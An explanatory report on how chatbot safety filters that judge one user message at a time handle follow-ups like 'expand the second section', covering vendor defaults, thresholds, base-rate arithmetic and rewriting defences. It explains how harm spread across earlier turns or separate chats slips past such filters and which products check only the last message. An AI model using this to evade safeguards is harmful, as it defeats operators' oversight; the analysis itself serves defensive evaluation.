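# Whether per-turn intent filters can catch harmful content requested as ordinary elaboration

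## What per-turn filters check and what an elaboration request looks like

Companies that offer chatbots built on large language models usually add filters, which are software that inspects text entering or leaving the model and can block it. Many of these filters check user messages one at a time. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. A per-turn intent filter is a keyword list or trained classifier that reads a single user message, without the rest of the conversation, and decides whether it shows an intent the operator disallows, such as wanting help with a fraud. A message that states a harmful aim outright gives the filter evidence of intent, but "expand the second section" gives it almost none, even though the reply may supply the part that makes a harmful document usable.

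An elaboration request asks the assistant to expand, continue, detail, rewrite or format material already in the conversation. People often send such requests for innocent reasons. Whether filters can catch the harmful ones depends first on where the filters sit in the chatbot and what text they receive.

### One message through a guarded chatbot

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a typical arrangement, used in Amazon's cloud service for renting models. An input filter first checks the user's message against every policy the operator has configured. If the filter detects a violation, the service returns a prewritten refusal and discards the model call. Otherwise the model writes a reply, and an output filter checks that too. The service then delivers the reply unchanged, masks sensitive details, or replaces it with a prewritten message. Blocking a message at the input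 is cheaper because AWS charges only for the check. When a reply is blocked at the output, the operator also pays for the model call.

On Microsoft's Azure cloud, a blocked prompt produces an error, and a filtered reply normally comes back empty. But many chat products stream, showing the text while the model is still writing it. In that case, Microsoft's service sends each segment as the model completes it and stops once it detects a harmful one, so the user has already received the earlier segments. For agents, which are systems that let a model operate other software, Microsoft also offers checks on the instruction the model sends to a tool and on what the tool sends back.

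This design doesn't require the input filter to read only the newest message, but developers often set it up that way. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* describes a filter that assesses all the messages in a conversation by default, but assesses only the marked text if a developer marks part of it. (The documentation contradicts itself on whether this applies to word lists.) Its example marks only the latest message of a chat, so the filter doesn't read the earlier ones. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a setting that does the marking automatically, and the stated benefits are speed and lower cost. LangChain, another toolkit, documents a component that screens the last human message before the agent runs and the last AI message afterwards.

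On the issue tracker for Drupal, a system for running websites, the developer abhisekmazumdar reported as a defect that two plugins received the whole chat history but inspected only the last message (*Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*). A follow-up that looked harmless by itself would therefore pass, whatever had come before it.

Lakera, a security company, screens the last interaction with the earlier messages as context, assuming that previous calls have already screened those messages. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) notes that several deployed moderation systems now use conversation context too. Per-turn filtering is therefore one configuration among several, and a guard that can read a whole conversation becomes a per-turn filter if a developer passes it only one message.

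### Keyword lists, classifiers and guard models

The simplest filter is a word list. The version in AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* holds up to 10,000 custom entries of at most three words each and blocks exact matches in prompts or replies. An operator can read the list and know exactly what it will block, but a match doesn't show how the user is using the word. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) gives an idea of the size of this problem. The study ran a lexicon over chat logs with a safeguard for very long messages, then switched the safeguard off. Flags for profanity, insults, threats and sexual content rose by between 27% and 33%, and these were the categories in which pasted books, fiction and code had made the lexicon less precise. A word list may therefore block a pasted chapter of a crime novel, but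 it will let through a request for "more detail".

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and returns a score, so it can respond to phrasing that no list contains. A guard model is a language model trained to label messages or replies as safe or unsafe under a list of harm categories. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes one trained on more than 1.19 million samples. The model receives instructions, the harm categories, the dialogue and a fixed output format. It grades either the user's latest message or the assistant's reply as safe, controversial or unsafe, and gives a category. For a reply, it also reports whether the assistant refused. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) explains that refusal needs its own label because a guard may otherwise score a safe refusal as a violation.

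A filter's results depend on its list of harm categories as much as on its model. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) ran 258 therapy conversations through three moderation models. Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1% of the annotated material, OpenAI's moderation model 2%, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 28%. About nine in ten of the Llama Guard flags fell under a single category, which treats specialised medical, legal or financial advice as unsafe. Most of the gap therefore came from a decision about what to count as harm, so it is weak evidence of which model classifies text more accurately.

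### From a score to a decision

Someone has to choose the threshold at which a filter's score blocks a prompt. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a small experiment with 970 test prompts, shows two ways of using thresholds. In one, the filter blocked every prompt with an estimated probability of harm of 0.5 or more. In the other, it passed prompts below 0.3 and blocked those at 0.9 or above. For prompts in between, the model wrote its reply and the filter judged the reply instead.

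Commercial services tend to replace the numbers with named levels. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the filter assigns each text a confidence of none, low, medium or high for each harm category, and the operator chooses a strength:

| Filter strength | Blocks text that the filter rates as harmful with | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Low | high confidence | medium, low, none |
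| Medium | high or medium confidence | low, none |
| High | high, medium or low confidence | none |

Text rated "none" passes at every filter strength. A bare "expand the second section" would presumably get that rating, so a stronger filter would block more of other people's messages and still let this one through. AWS's thresholds are based on how confident the filter is that the content is harmful, while Microsoft's are based on how severe the content is. Microsoft's thresholds would not catch this request either, because it contains nothing severe.

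Two measures describe how well a threshold works. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a defence flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If 20 of 1,000 messages are harmful and a filter flags 15 of them, its recall is 75%. If it also flags 49 of the 980 harmless messages, its false-positive rate is 5%. In total it flags 64 messages, of which only 15 are harmful. Because harmful messages are rare in ordinary traffic, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most of the people a filter stops have done nothing wrong.

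Lowering a filter's threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so neither figure is very informative without the other. *ExpGuard* (2026), which tests guards on finance, medicine and law, measures recall at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, Llama Guard 3 caught 35.5% of the harmful prompts overall, with 48.3% caught in finance but only 21.4% in medicine. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also chose thresholds based on how many refusals users would tolerate. They set their classifiers, built at Anthropic to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs. They used this target for both an older pair of separate input and output filters and a newer exchange classifier, which judges the reply in the context of the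 request while the model is still writing.

There may be no threshold that suits all traffic. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts controversial material as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. F1, the usual summary score, combines recall with precision, which is the share of flags that are correct (15 out of 64 in the count above). On the ToxicChat benchmark, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 score of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the Aegis benchmark, strict mode scored higher, at 91.4 compared with 76.0 for loose mode.

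### What an elaboration request contains

Real elaboration requests are short. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' messages to ChatGPT, records "can you elaborate more on 2" and "write that in simpler words". *ThoughtTrace* (2026) has a class for follow-ups that extend, deepen or build on the prior task, and separates these from revisions of earlier work. Elaboration requests can be either, since "make it longer" belongs to the first class and "rewrite it more formally" arguably to the second. The difference hardly matters for a per-turn filter, because both messages refer to material that isn't in the message itself.

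*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) calls such messages referential, meaning that the right response depends on text that exists only in the assistant's earlier replies. An example is "sharpen sentence 2". Neither a person nor a machine could tell from the message alone what the result will contain.

In normal use, a large share of user messages depend on earlier text. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort user messages from real multi-turn conversations and found that 36.4% were self-contained. The rest depended on something earlier in the conversation, though sometimes only on one of the user's own messages.

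Edit requests add very little information. Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, collected 12,298 of them from WildChat, for text such as code, documents and e-mails. The paper separates requests that bring in new information, such as a name or a constraint, from those that do not, such as requests to shorten, correct or translate. Kikuta's averages imply that roughly three quarters of the test cases bring in nothing new. For these, the best of eight language models predicted the user's request within five guesses 57% of the time, compared with 18% for requests with new information. A message that a model can so often predict from the draft gives little evidence of who sent it or why. The collection leaves out conversations with toxic content, so these figures cover only innocent editing.

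### Four places where the harm may lie

When an elaboration request leads to harm, the harmful material may be in text that the user pasted into the message, such as a threatening letter followed by "make this longer". A per-turn filter checks the letter along with the request and may well catch it. If the user pasted the letter two messages earlier, the filter checks only the new message, which refers to the letter but doesn't contain it.

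The harm may also be in the reply, which does not exist yet when the input filter runs. Berlin and Swanda (2026) label intent and content separately in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. In one of their examples, a user asks for a summary of a public forum thread. The request carries no intent to harass anyone, but if the thread coordinates abuse of a real person, the summary may pass that abuse on.

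Finally, the harm may arise only when the user combines several replies that are each harmless alone. In that case, an output filter that checks each reply separately does no better than the input filter.

A filter that reads one message could therefore detect harm only in the first of these places, and only when the user pasted the text into that message. The table below extends the comparison to filters that read other inputs. "Present" means that the filter can read the material, though it may still misjudge it.

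| Where the harm lies | Filter reads the latest message | Filter reads the latest reply | Filter reads the conversation, including the new reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text pasted into the latest message | Present | Present if the reply repeats it | Present |
| Earlier turns | Absent | Present if the reply repeats it | Present |
| The reply not yet written | Absent | Present once written | Present once written |
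| The sum of several replies | Absent | Absent | Present if the user stayed in one conversation |

A bank employee and a fraudster might each use a chatbot to draft a notice to the bank's customers. The employee is announcing a real change to their accounts, while the fraudster is faking such an announcement to get their login details. Once the drafts are in their conversations, both users send the same message: "expand the second paragraph and make it sound more official".

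Whether a filter can catch the harmful letter depends on whether it scans the request, the reply or the conversation. A filter that reads only the request receives the same text from both users, so a given threshold will block both or neither. An output filter can check two different letters against its rules, but the fraudster wants his to look as much like the bank's as possible. A filter that scans the conversation also reads his earlier messages, which may contain evidence of his intent, though he may have been careful to leave none.

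## Why a filter that reads one request can miss the harm

The bank employee and the fraudster sent the same sentence, but harmful and harmless requests in real traffic won't always match so closely. People polishing a scam may phrase their edits a little differently from people polishing a newsletter. A better filter can detect more of that difference, but how much the messages differ limits how well any filter can tell them apart.

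### What keyword lists and classifiers respond to

A keyword list matches words regardless of their meaning. In an example from AWS, a list that blocks "background" would match the harmless phrase "some additional background information". A keyword list would also miss a request to "expand the second section" of a harmful document, because none of those words suggests harm.

An operator could add "expand", "continue" and "more detail" to the filter's word list, but the filter would then block nearly everyone who edits a document with the chatbot. Adding words from harmful subjects would catch few of these requests, because people who ask for an edit seldom repeat what the document is about. Most of the edit requests that Kikuta tested added nothing new, so such a list would match very little in them.

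Operators can also use word lists to suppress flags. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* describe a preview feature from September 2026 that lets operators list words, phrases and patterns to reduce false alarms from the classifiers in Model Armor, Google's service for screening prompts and replies. This may spare some harmless users a block, but it can't help the classifiers find harmful requests they would otherwise miss.

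A classifier can recognise a disallowed subject without an exact match. In AWS's tutorial, the developer forbids heavy metal music with a short definition and one sample phrase, and the guardrail then blocks a request for a heavy metal playlist. AWS next suggests the request "List all genres of rock music", which does not mention heavy metal, and tells the developer to expect an assessment of the output. A complete answer would include heavy metal, so the forbidden topic first appears in the reply. A request to elaborate can lead to harm in the same way, and it usually contains even less information about its subject.

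### The limit on any filter that reads only the message

Suppose someone could sort all elaboration requests into harmful cases, where the reply would help the user do harm, and harmless ones. Let p(x) be the share of harmful cases in which the user sends the text x, and q(x) the corresponding share of harmless cases. Any filter that reads only the message is equivalent to a list of the texts it flags. Its recall is the sum of p(x) over those texts, and its false-positive rate is the sum of q(x) over them. Recall minus the false-positive rate is therefore the sum of p(x) − q(x) over the flagged texts.

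This sum is largest when the filter flags exactly the texts that are more common in harmful cases, since any other text adds zero or a negative amount. Mathematicians call the largest possible value the total variation distance between the two distributions of messages:

recall − false-positive rate ≤ ½ × the sum, over all texts, of |p(x) − q(x)|

The factor of one half corrects for double counting. Since p and q each add up to 1, whatever p has in excess on some texts, q must have in excess on others, and the absolute differences include both. The distance is 0 if both groups send the same texts equally often, and 1 if no text comes from both groups.

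The following numbers are invented. Imagine that users only ever phrase elaboration requests in three ways:

| Phrasing | Share of harmful cases | Share of harmless cases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Expand the second section" | 60% | 70% | −10 points |
| "Add more detail" | 30% | 28% | +2 points |
| "Make it look more official" | 10% | 2% | +8 points |

The absolute differences add up to 20 points, so the largest possible gap between recall and false-positive rate is half that, or 10 points. A filter reaches this gap by flagging "add more detail" and "make it look more official", which gives a recall of 40% and a false-positive rate of 30%. If it flags all three phrasings, it catches every harmful case and blocks every harmless one, so the gap is zero.

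Few operators would accept a false-positive rate of 30%. Flagging only "make it look more official" gives a recall of 10% and a false-positive rate of 2%. Flagging that phrasing half the time would cut the false-positive rate to 1% and recall to 5%. No other rule does better at a 1% false-positive rate, because even the most suspicious phrasing is only five times as common in harmful cases as in harmless ones.

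A larger model or more training data can help a filter find the best texts to flag, but neither changes how often each group sends those texts. The limit still applies even if the filter flags some texts at random, because an average of several gaps can't exceed the largest one.

How well a filter can do in practice depends on the messages. When users state a harmful aim outright, their messages differ clearly from harmless ones, and a filter may do very well. A product's overall recall can therefore look good while its recall on elaboration requests is poor. Users who know that a certain phrasing attracts attention can also choose a more common one, which makes their messages harder to distinguish from harmless ones. Measuring how much harmful and harmless elaboration requests actually differ would require a large set of them and reliable knowledge of what each user went on to do, which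 an operator rarely has.

### What better training gains

Most safety classifiers label a prompt safe or harmful directly. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, tested whether a classifier improves if it must first write down what the user is trying to achieve. They took prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and kept the difficult ones, which their ensemble of classifiers scored between 0.35 and 0.65 for probability of harm. Annotators read each prompt on its own, described the user's intent in one sentence and judged whether it was harmful. This produced 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

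The team then trained models on these annotations in several ways. The simplest was to have the model imitate the annotators by writing the intent and then the label. This raised the average F1 score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, from 74.9 to 79.2 across five public benchmarks.

Reinforcement learning worked best. For each training prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, each with reasoning, a statement of intent and a label. An answer with the wrong label received no reward. If the label was right, another language model compared the stated intent with the annotator's, and a closer match received a higher reward. The trained model's average F1 was 83.6, compared with 81.5 for GPT-5.4 and 80.9 for Nemotron Safety 4B, the best existing guard model in the comparison.

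Only a small part of this improvement came from rewarding accurate statements of intent. A version that also wrote down the intent, but was rewarded only for the right label and format, reached 81.8. Its 95% confidence interval (80.7 to 83.0) overlaps slightly with that of the version rewarded for accurate intent (82.4 to 84.7).

The headline figures overstate the gain from another method, which trains the model to prefer the annotator's interpretation to a wrong one. The selected run scored 81.2, but the average over ten sets of training pairs was 79.5, barely above the model's score of 79.2 before this step. A variant that targeted wrong intents with correct labels averaged 78.6.

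In the same comparison, a team mostly independent of the models' developers tested six existing guard models, although two team members work at NVIDIA, which makes Nemotron. WildGuardTest contains adversarial prompts, many of which hide a harmful request behind a harmless-looking purpose. ToxicChat contains messages from real conversations with a chatbot.

| Model | F1 on WildGuardTest | F1 on ToxicChat | Average over five benchmarks |
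|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 73.8 | 44.1 | 69.1 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 51.2 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 88.8 | 65.2 | 80.4 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 88.8 | 68.1 | 80.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B | 87.1 | 64.3 | 80.7 |
| Nemotron Safety 4B | 85.2 | 73.3 | 80.9 |
| Ferrao and colleagues' best model | 86.3 | 74.3 | 83.6 |

A guard's score on one benchmark does not reliably predict its score on the other. WildGuard and GuardReasoner beat the new model on WildGuardTest but lose to it on ToxicChat, while ShieldGemma does far better on ToxicChat than on WildGuardTest. Some of the difference between a guard's two scores may come from the benchmarks, since F1 falls when harmful cases are rarer, even if recall and false-positive rate stay the same. The comparison leaves out Qwen3Guard. Its developers report that its loose mode did better on ToxicChat than any model in the table, but they may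 have used a different setup.

The simplest intent-trained model made 205 errors on WildGuardTest, and 69% of them were harmful prompts that it labelled safe, often because its statement of intent repeated the prompt's cover story. On ToxicChat it made 252 errors, split more evenly between missed harmful prompts and false alarms, and many of the false alarms came from words associated with harm. In a few of those cases it described the intent in nearly the same words as the reinforcement-trained model, but only the reinforcement-trained model gave the right label, so a model can describe a user's intent correctly and still mislabel the prompt because of a single word.

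Between them, the three more elaborate training methods corrected about 70% of the errors. An operator who deploys a single model would see fewer corrected, because the methods corrected different errors.

A better classifier can learn to find the harmful request in a prompt with a cover story, but "Expand the second section" contains no harmful request to find. An annotator who saw only that message could accurately write "the user wants a longer second section" whether it came from the employee or the fraudster. Even with complete prompts, annotators disagreed fairly often about harm. Their agreement was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ferrao and colleagues tested classification only on single prompts and say the gains may not carry over to multi-turn conversations.

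### Separate labels for intent and content

A single "harmful" label doesn't distinguish what the user wants from what the text contains. Berlin and Swanda of Cisco give each conversation two labels for every category of harm. The intent label records an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and the content label records harmful material in the conversation. Both apply to the whole conversation, so the labeller reads an elaboration request together with the draft it refers to and the reply it produced.

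If a user asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and the model refuses, the conversation has harmful intent but no harmful content. An innocent request to summarise an abusive forum thread is the reverse case, because the thread brings harmful content into the conversation without any harmful intent. An operator can act on either label. A public chatbot might block only harmful content, while a company might log harmful intent even after a refusal so its security team can investigate repeated attempts.

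The fraudster's conversation could be labeled for both harmful content and harmful intent, since the finished letter is harmful and his earlier messages may reveal his purpose. His last message, read alone, would justify neither label. A per-turn intent filter tries to assign only the intent label, using a small part of the evidence.

To make the labels consistent, Berlin and Swanda wrote a long rule document, which they call a constitution, for each category. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines, including decision rules, exclusions and worked examples. A language model reads the whole document each time it labels a conversation.

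They tested this on conversations from WildChat. For each of three categories, they sampled 200 conversations that their system flagged as suspect and 1,000 that were probably harmless, then reweighted the results to match ordinary traffic. Six language models labelled each conversation twice, once using a one-paragraph definition and once using the constitution. GPT-5.4 Mini's harassment intent labels improved the most. It disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 22.9 conversations per 1,000 when both used the short definition and on 0.4 per 1,000 when both used the constitution.

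Human labellers gained less from the long documents than language models did. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful test requests, three people given the constitution for non-violent crime were not unanimous about intent in 301 cases per 1,000. Three language models given the same document were not unanimous in 84 per 1,000. For harassment the difference was small, at 43 for the people and 38 for the models.

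These figures measure agreement, and models can agree on a wrong answer. Most WildChat conversations are plainly harmless, which makes agreement easy. Under the constitution, the sample contained as few as 16 positive cases of harassment. Berlin and Swanda also checked a sample of the 191 disagreements that remained among the three strongest models. Most were ambiguous, and the verdict depended on how suspicious the reader already was of the user. Reading the whole conversation gives a labeller more evidence about intent, but sometimes not enough to settle it.

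GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest GPT-5.4 model in the test, disagreed with Opus on harassment intent in 5.9 cases per 1,000 even with the constitution. When the two disagreed on whether a conversation had either label, Nano was the one that flagged it 93% of the time. It matched harmful keywords and ignored the exclusions that followed them, so it treated fictional characters as real targets and people who waste scammers' time as criminals. An operator who wants a fast, cheap filter would probably choose a model of about this size. Giving it the full conversation could add false alarms, because it would have more keywords to match.

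### What commercial filters read by default

Whether a deployed filter receives any of this earlier evidence depends on the product and the developer who connects it. Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* recommends per-turn filtering for chat applications. It tells developers to send Model Armor each new user message without the conversation history. The service's release notes through October 2026 list no feature for reading earlier turns.

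Length is no longer an obvious reason for the advice. In May 2025, all of Model Armor's filters supported up to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). By August 2026, the filters for harmful content and for attempts to manipulate the model accepted up to 65,536 tokens, so many conversations would fit in full.

Microsoft's Foundry platform checks the latest user content for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm by default. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails checks every message by default, but it skips what tools return to the model. If an agent fetches a document with a tool and the user writes "expand the second section", the guardrail checks the request and the reply but not the document.

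Companies that connect these services to other software also choose how much of a conversation to check. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* describes a plugin that sends the last chat message to Google's service by default. Kong's *AI Azure Content Safety Policy* allows either the full chat history or only the user's content to be sent to Microsoft's service. Microsoft's text service does not keep track of a conversation for the developer, at least as mozilla.ai's guardrail library uses it. According to the library's page *Azure Content Safety*, the developer passes in a single piece of text and gets back severity scores. Writer, which sells tools for building AI applications, checks only the last message in chat apps that customers build without code.

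| Product or connection | Text it checks on the user's side by default |
|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails (Converse API) | All messages, but not tool results |
| Microsoft Foundry | Latest user content |
| Google Model Armor | Whatever the developer sends; Google recommends the latest message only |
| Kong's plugin for Model Armor | Last chat message |
| LangChain's component for Azure | Last user message |
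| Writer's no-code chat apps | Last message |

Operators can change some of these settings. LangChain lets a developer supply a function that selects the text to screen, which could include earlier turns. Bedrock logs the number of characters the guardrail assessed, so an operator can check how much text it covers. In AWS's sample log, that was 39 of 72 characters. Most of these products can also check replies, so a customer doesn't have to rely on the request alone.

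A filter that receives the full history may still check each message separately and find nothing wrong with any of them. AWS's *Concepts* describes another Bedrock interface that accepts one message or a sequence of several turns and evaluates the messages in order. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check, and the developer chooses the threshold and the response, according to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*. Neither page explains how an earlier message affects the score of a later one, so a developer would have to test whether the same elaboration request scores differently after a harmful draft than after a harmless one.

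### Rewriting the message before classifying it

If a request lacks the details a filter needs, a language model could add them from the conversation. It could rewrite "expand the second paragraph" as a request that makes sense on its own. The fraudster's request might become "expand the paragraph that asks the bank's customers to confirm their passwords", and the employee's "expand the paragraph that explains the new account fees". An ordinary filter could then tell the two requests apart.

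Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) present a related defence in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*. A language model rewrites the user's input as a plain English instruction with the same core intent, without answering it. The system then checks whether the chatbot would refuse the plain version. The idea is that safety training covers plain English better than more unusual kinds of input. They report that the defence significantly improved refusals of harmful inputs without making the models refuse too many harmless ones.

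That result is stronger evidence for rewriting in general than for rewriting elaboration requests. The test conversations contained only the user's messages, so the rewriter could recover the whole request from them. An elaboration request often refers to text that the assistant wrote. The models tested were also older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, and newer models may rewrite better or benefit less from rewriting.

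The total variation limit shows why the rewriter needs the history. If it reads only the latest message, any decision based on the rewritten text is also a decision based on the original message, so the same limit applies. Rewriting may make the message easier to classify, but it can't add evidence. If the rewriter also reads the earlier turns, the limit depends on messages and histories together, so it is at least as high as before and may be much higher.

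Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an earlier turn asks for customers' login details in 50% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones. A filter that reads the history could flag those conversations, giving a gap of 45 points between the two rates. If the rewriter includes this detail in the new request four times out of five, a filter that reads only the rewritten request flags 40% of harmful cases and 4% of harmless ones, a gap of 36 points. In this example, filtering the rewritten request works much better than filtering the original message, but worse than filtering the whole conversation.

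A rewriter can also get the intent wrong. When Ferrao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B describe the intent behind their difficult prompts, its descriptions were less similar in meaning to the annotators' than the annotators' were to each other (scores of 0.50 and 0.62). If the user's earlier messages contain a cover story, a weak rewriter may repeat it, and the filter would then judge the cover story. A rewriter could also make a harmless request look harmful by adding an alarming word from a harmless draft.

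A stronger rewriter would presumably make fewer such mistakes, and Broomfield and colleagues recommend one at least as capable as the chatbot. That is a lot of computation for a check on every turn. Ferrao and colleagues' classifiers take 5 to 25 milliseconds per prompt, whereas a rewriter of the recommended size would add a call to a full chatbot model before the reply could begin. Most messages would need rewriting, since most of those Huang and colleagues sorted depended on something earlier in the conversation.

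Of the four places where the harm may lie, rewriting mainly helps with earlier turns. If the rewriter has the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages, it can bring harmful material from an old draft into the text that the filter reads. The filter can already read harmful text that the user pasted into the latest message, and a rewriter that shortens the message might remove that text.

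Rewriting a request to make it clearer may help the filter predict the model's reply, but the filter still has to judge the request before that reply exists. "Expand the section on how the scam works" could lead to either a warning for consumers or a usable script. When the harm comes from several replies together, a rewritten request still covers only the newest part. The rewriter could keep a summary of what the earlier replies supplied, but the system would then be judging the conversation rather than the request, and it would have nothing to summarise if the user opened a new chat for each part.

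## How ordinary drafting and editing limit what a filter can block

Even if a filter can partly distinguish harmful elaboration requests from harmless ones, the harmless ones are far more common in real traffic. Drafting and editing are among the main uses of chatbots, and much of that work involves asking for changes to existing text. A filter that wrongly blocks even a small share of these requests therefore affects a very large number of people.

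### How much chatbot use is drafting and editing

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used language models to sort about 1.1 million messages from consumer accounts by topic. Writing made up 24% of all messages in July 2025, down from 36% a year earlier. It made up about 40% of work-related messages. In roughly two thirds of the writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to edit, summarise, translate or otherwise change text they had supplied.

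ChatGPT received about 2.6 billion consumer messages a day in June 2025, so these shares imply about 420 million requests a day to modify a text. Not all of them are hard for a per-turn filter, since many users paste the text into the same message. But the figure leaves out elaboration requests on other topics. In an example from Chatterji and colleagues, a user asks for three cultural activities to do with teenagers and then writes "10 more". The team gave most of its classifiers the ten previous messages so they could work out what each user wanted. The classifiers needed that context even to sort messages by topic, which is presumably easier than judging whether someone means harm.

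Later data show the same pattern. In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) listed writing among the three leading uses of ChatGPT, which by then had more than a billion users. At work, people were more than twice as likely to ask it to produce something or carry out a task as they were outside work. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages up to September 2026, shows that writing came up more often at work. Both leave out company accounts, so writing's share of all ChatGPT use may be higher than its share of consumer messages.

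A separate study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Writing was the largest category of work conversations in all four countries, at 28% to 42%. But most conversations there were personal, and only 18.5% of all conversations in the Indian sample were about work.

In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations with its Claude models by what they produced. Written deliverables, such as documents and presentations, accounted for about a third of conversations in its chat and Cowork products, and documents and reports alone accounted for 15%. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. A per-turn filter would have to judge such a conversation 13 times, and could raise a false alarm each time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the median session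 that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt, so a filter on user messages would have to judge the whole article from that prompt.

### A million elaboration requests

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of a million elaboration requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

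The general formula, where h is the harmful share of requests, is:

share of flags that are correct = (h × recall) ÷ (h × recall + (1 − h) × false-positive rate)

When h is very small, harmless requests account for most of the denominator unless the false-positive rate is also very small. The table shows what would happen if the operator could lower that rate without losing any recall.

| False-positive rate | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
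|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |
| 0.009% | 90 | about 90 | 50% |

This result depends on the assumption that 100 of the million requests are harmful. If 1,000 were harmful, the filter with a 1% false-positive rate would flag 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so 8% of its flags would be correct. That is much better, but the filter would still block about eleven harmless requests for each harmful one it caught.

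A filter with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag more than four million of the 420 million daily requests to modify a text. At a rate of 0.05%, it would wrongly flag about 210,000. Operators aim for rates this low. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. A higher rate may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a slower and more careful check, because most users would then notice at most a delay.

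In practice, recall would also fall, because the operator would have to raise the threshold, which would let through harmful requests with middling scores. Recall would stay at 90% only if nearly all harmful requests scored higher than nearly all harmless ones.

To reach the table's 90% recall with a 1% false-positive rate, a filter must flag texts that are 90 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. With the same recall and a 0.05% false-positive rate, they must be 1,800 times as common. A message that names a weapon and a victim might be that much more common among harmful requests, but "make it sound more official" almost certainly isn't.

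In the invented example with three phrasings, the most suspicious one was only five times as common in harmful cases as in harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best filter for that traffic had a recall of 5%, so out of the million requests it would flag 5 harmful and 9,999 harmless ones. To lower its false-positive rate to 0.05%, it could flag only one in forty messages with that phrasing, and its recall would drop to 0.25%. It would then flag about 500 harmless requests per million and catch one harmful request for every four million requests it screened.

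In both cases, only one flag in about 2,000 would be correct. With a higher threshold, this filter annoys fewer people, but its flags are no more reliable.

Even 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate is a generous assumption. At that false-positive rate, Llama Guard 3 caught little more than a third of the harmful prompts in *ExpGuard*, and those prompts contain far more evidence of harm than a bare request to expand a section.

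### Exempting workflow commands

One response to these numbers is to tell the filter to let ordinary editing commands through. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, describe such a filter for public-service chatbots in Singapore. It looks for prompt attacks, which are attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards or make it produce harmful content.

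The filter is a general-purpose language model with detailed written instructions. It disregards any fictional or academic framing and sorts the user's request into a category, such as a factual overview or a request for detailed harmful methods. It writes a provisional verdict, a critique of that verdict, and then a final verdict with a confidence level. The workflow instructions category covers commands like "create charts" and "restore the previous version", which count as legitimate "regardless of assertive phrasing" unless the user is explicitly trying to bypass the safeguards.

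Such an exemption is reasonable because real users send harmless messages that contain wording typical of attacks. One user told the chatbot to change its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) so that all replies would be 600 characters or less, "no excuses". Another pasted part of a configuration file in which several lines began with "Ignore" and asked whether to add another entry.

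Le and colleagues tested the filter on 770 harmless messages from the chatbots' real traffic, some chosen because they resembled attacks, and on 159 automatically generated attacks. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report.

| Detector | Attacks flagged, out of 159 | Harmless messages flagged, out of 770 |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI's classifier | 63 (40%) | 133 (17%) |
| Meta's Prompt Guard | 25 (16%) | 37 (5%) |
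| Qwen3Guard, smallest version | 86 (54%) | 74 (10%) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 117 (74%) | 15 (2%) |
| Le and colleagues' judge, using Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (the deployed version) | 138 (87%) | 30 (4%) |
| Le and colleagues' judge, using GPT-5.1 | 125 (79%) | 3 (0.4%) |

The deployed version catches more attacks than the GPT-5.1 version but flags ten times as many harmless messages. The two use different models at the same threshold, so comparing them doesn't show how moving the threshold would affect either one. GPT-5.1 also took about four seconds per message, versus one and a half for the deployed model, which matters if the user has to wait for the verdict.

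Le and colleagues did not test the judge without the exemption, so it is unclear how much the exemption contributed. Their instructions had a higher F1 score than those in OpenAI's Guardrails library in every comparison using the same models. But these instructions also require the critique and several intermediate judgements, any of which could explain the difference.
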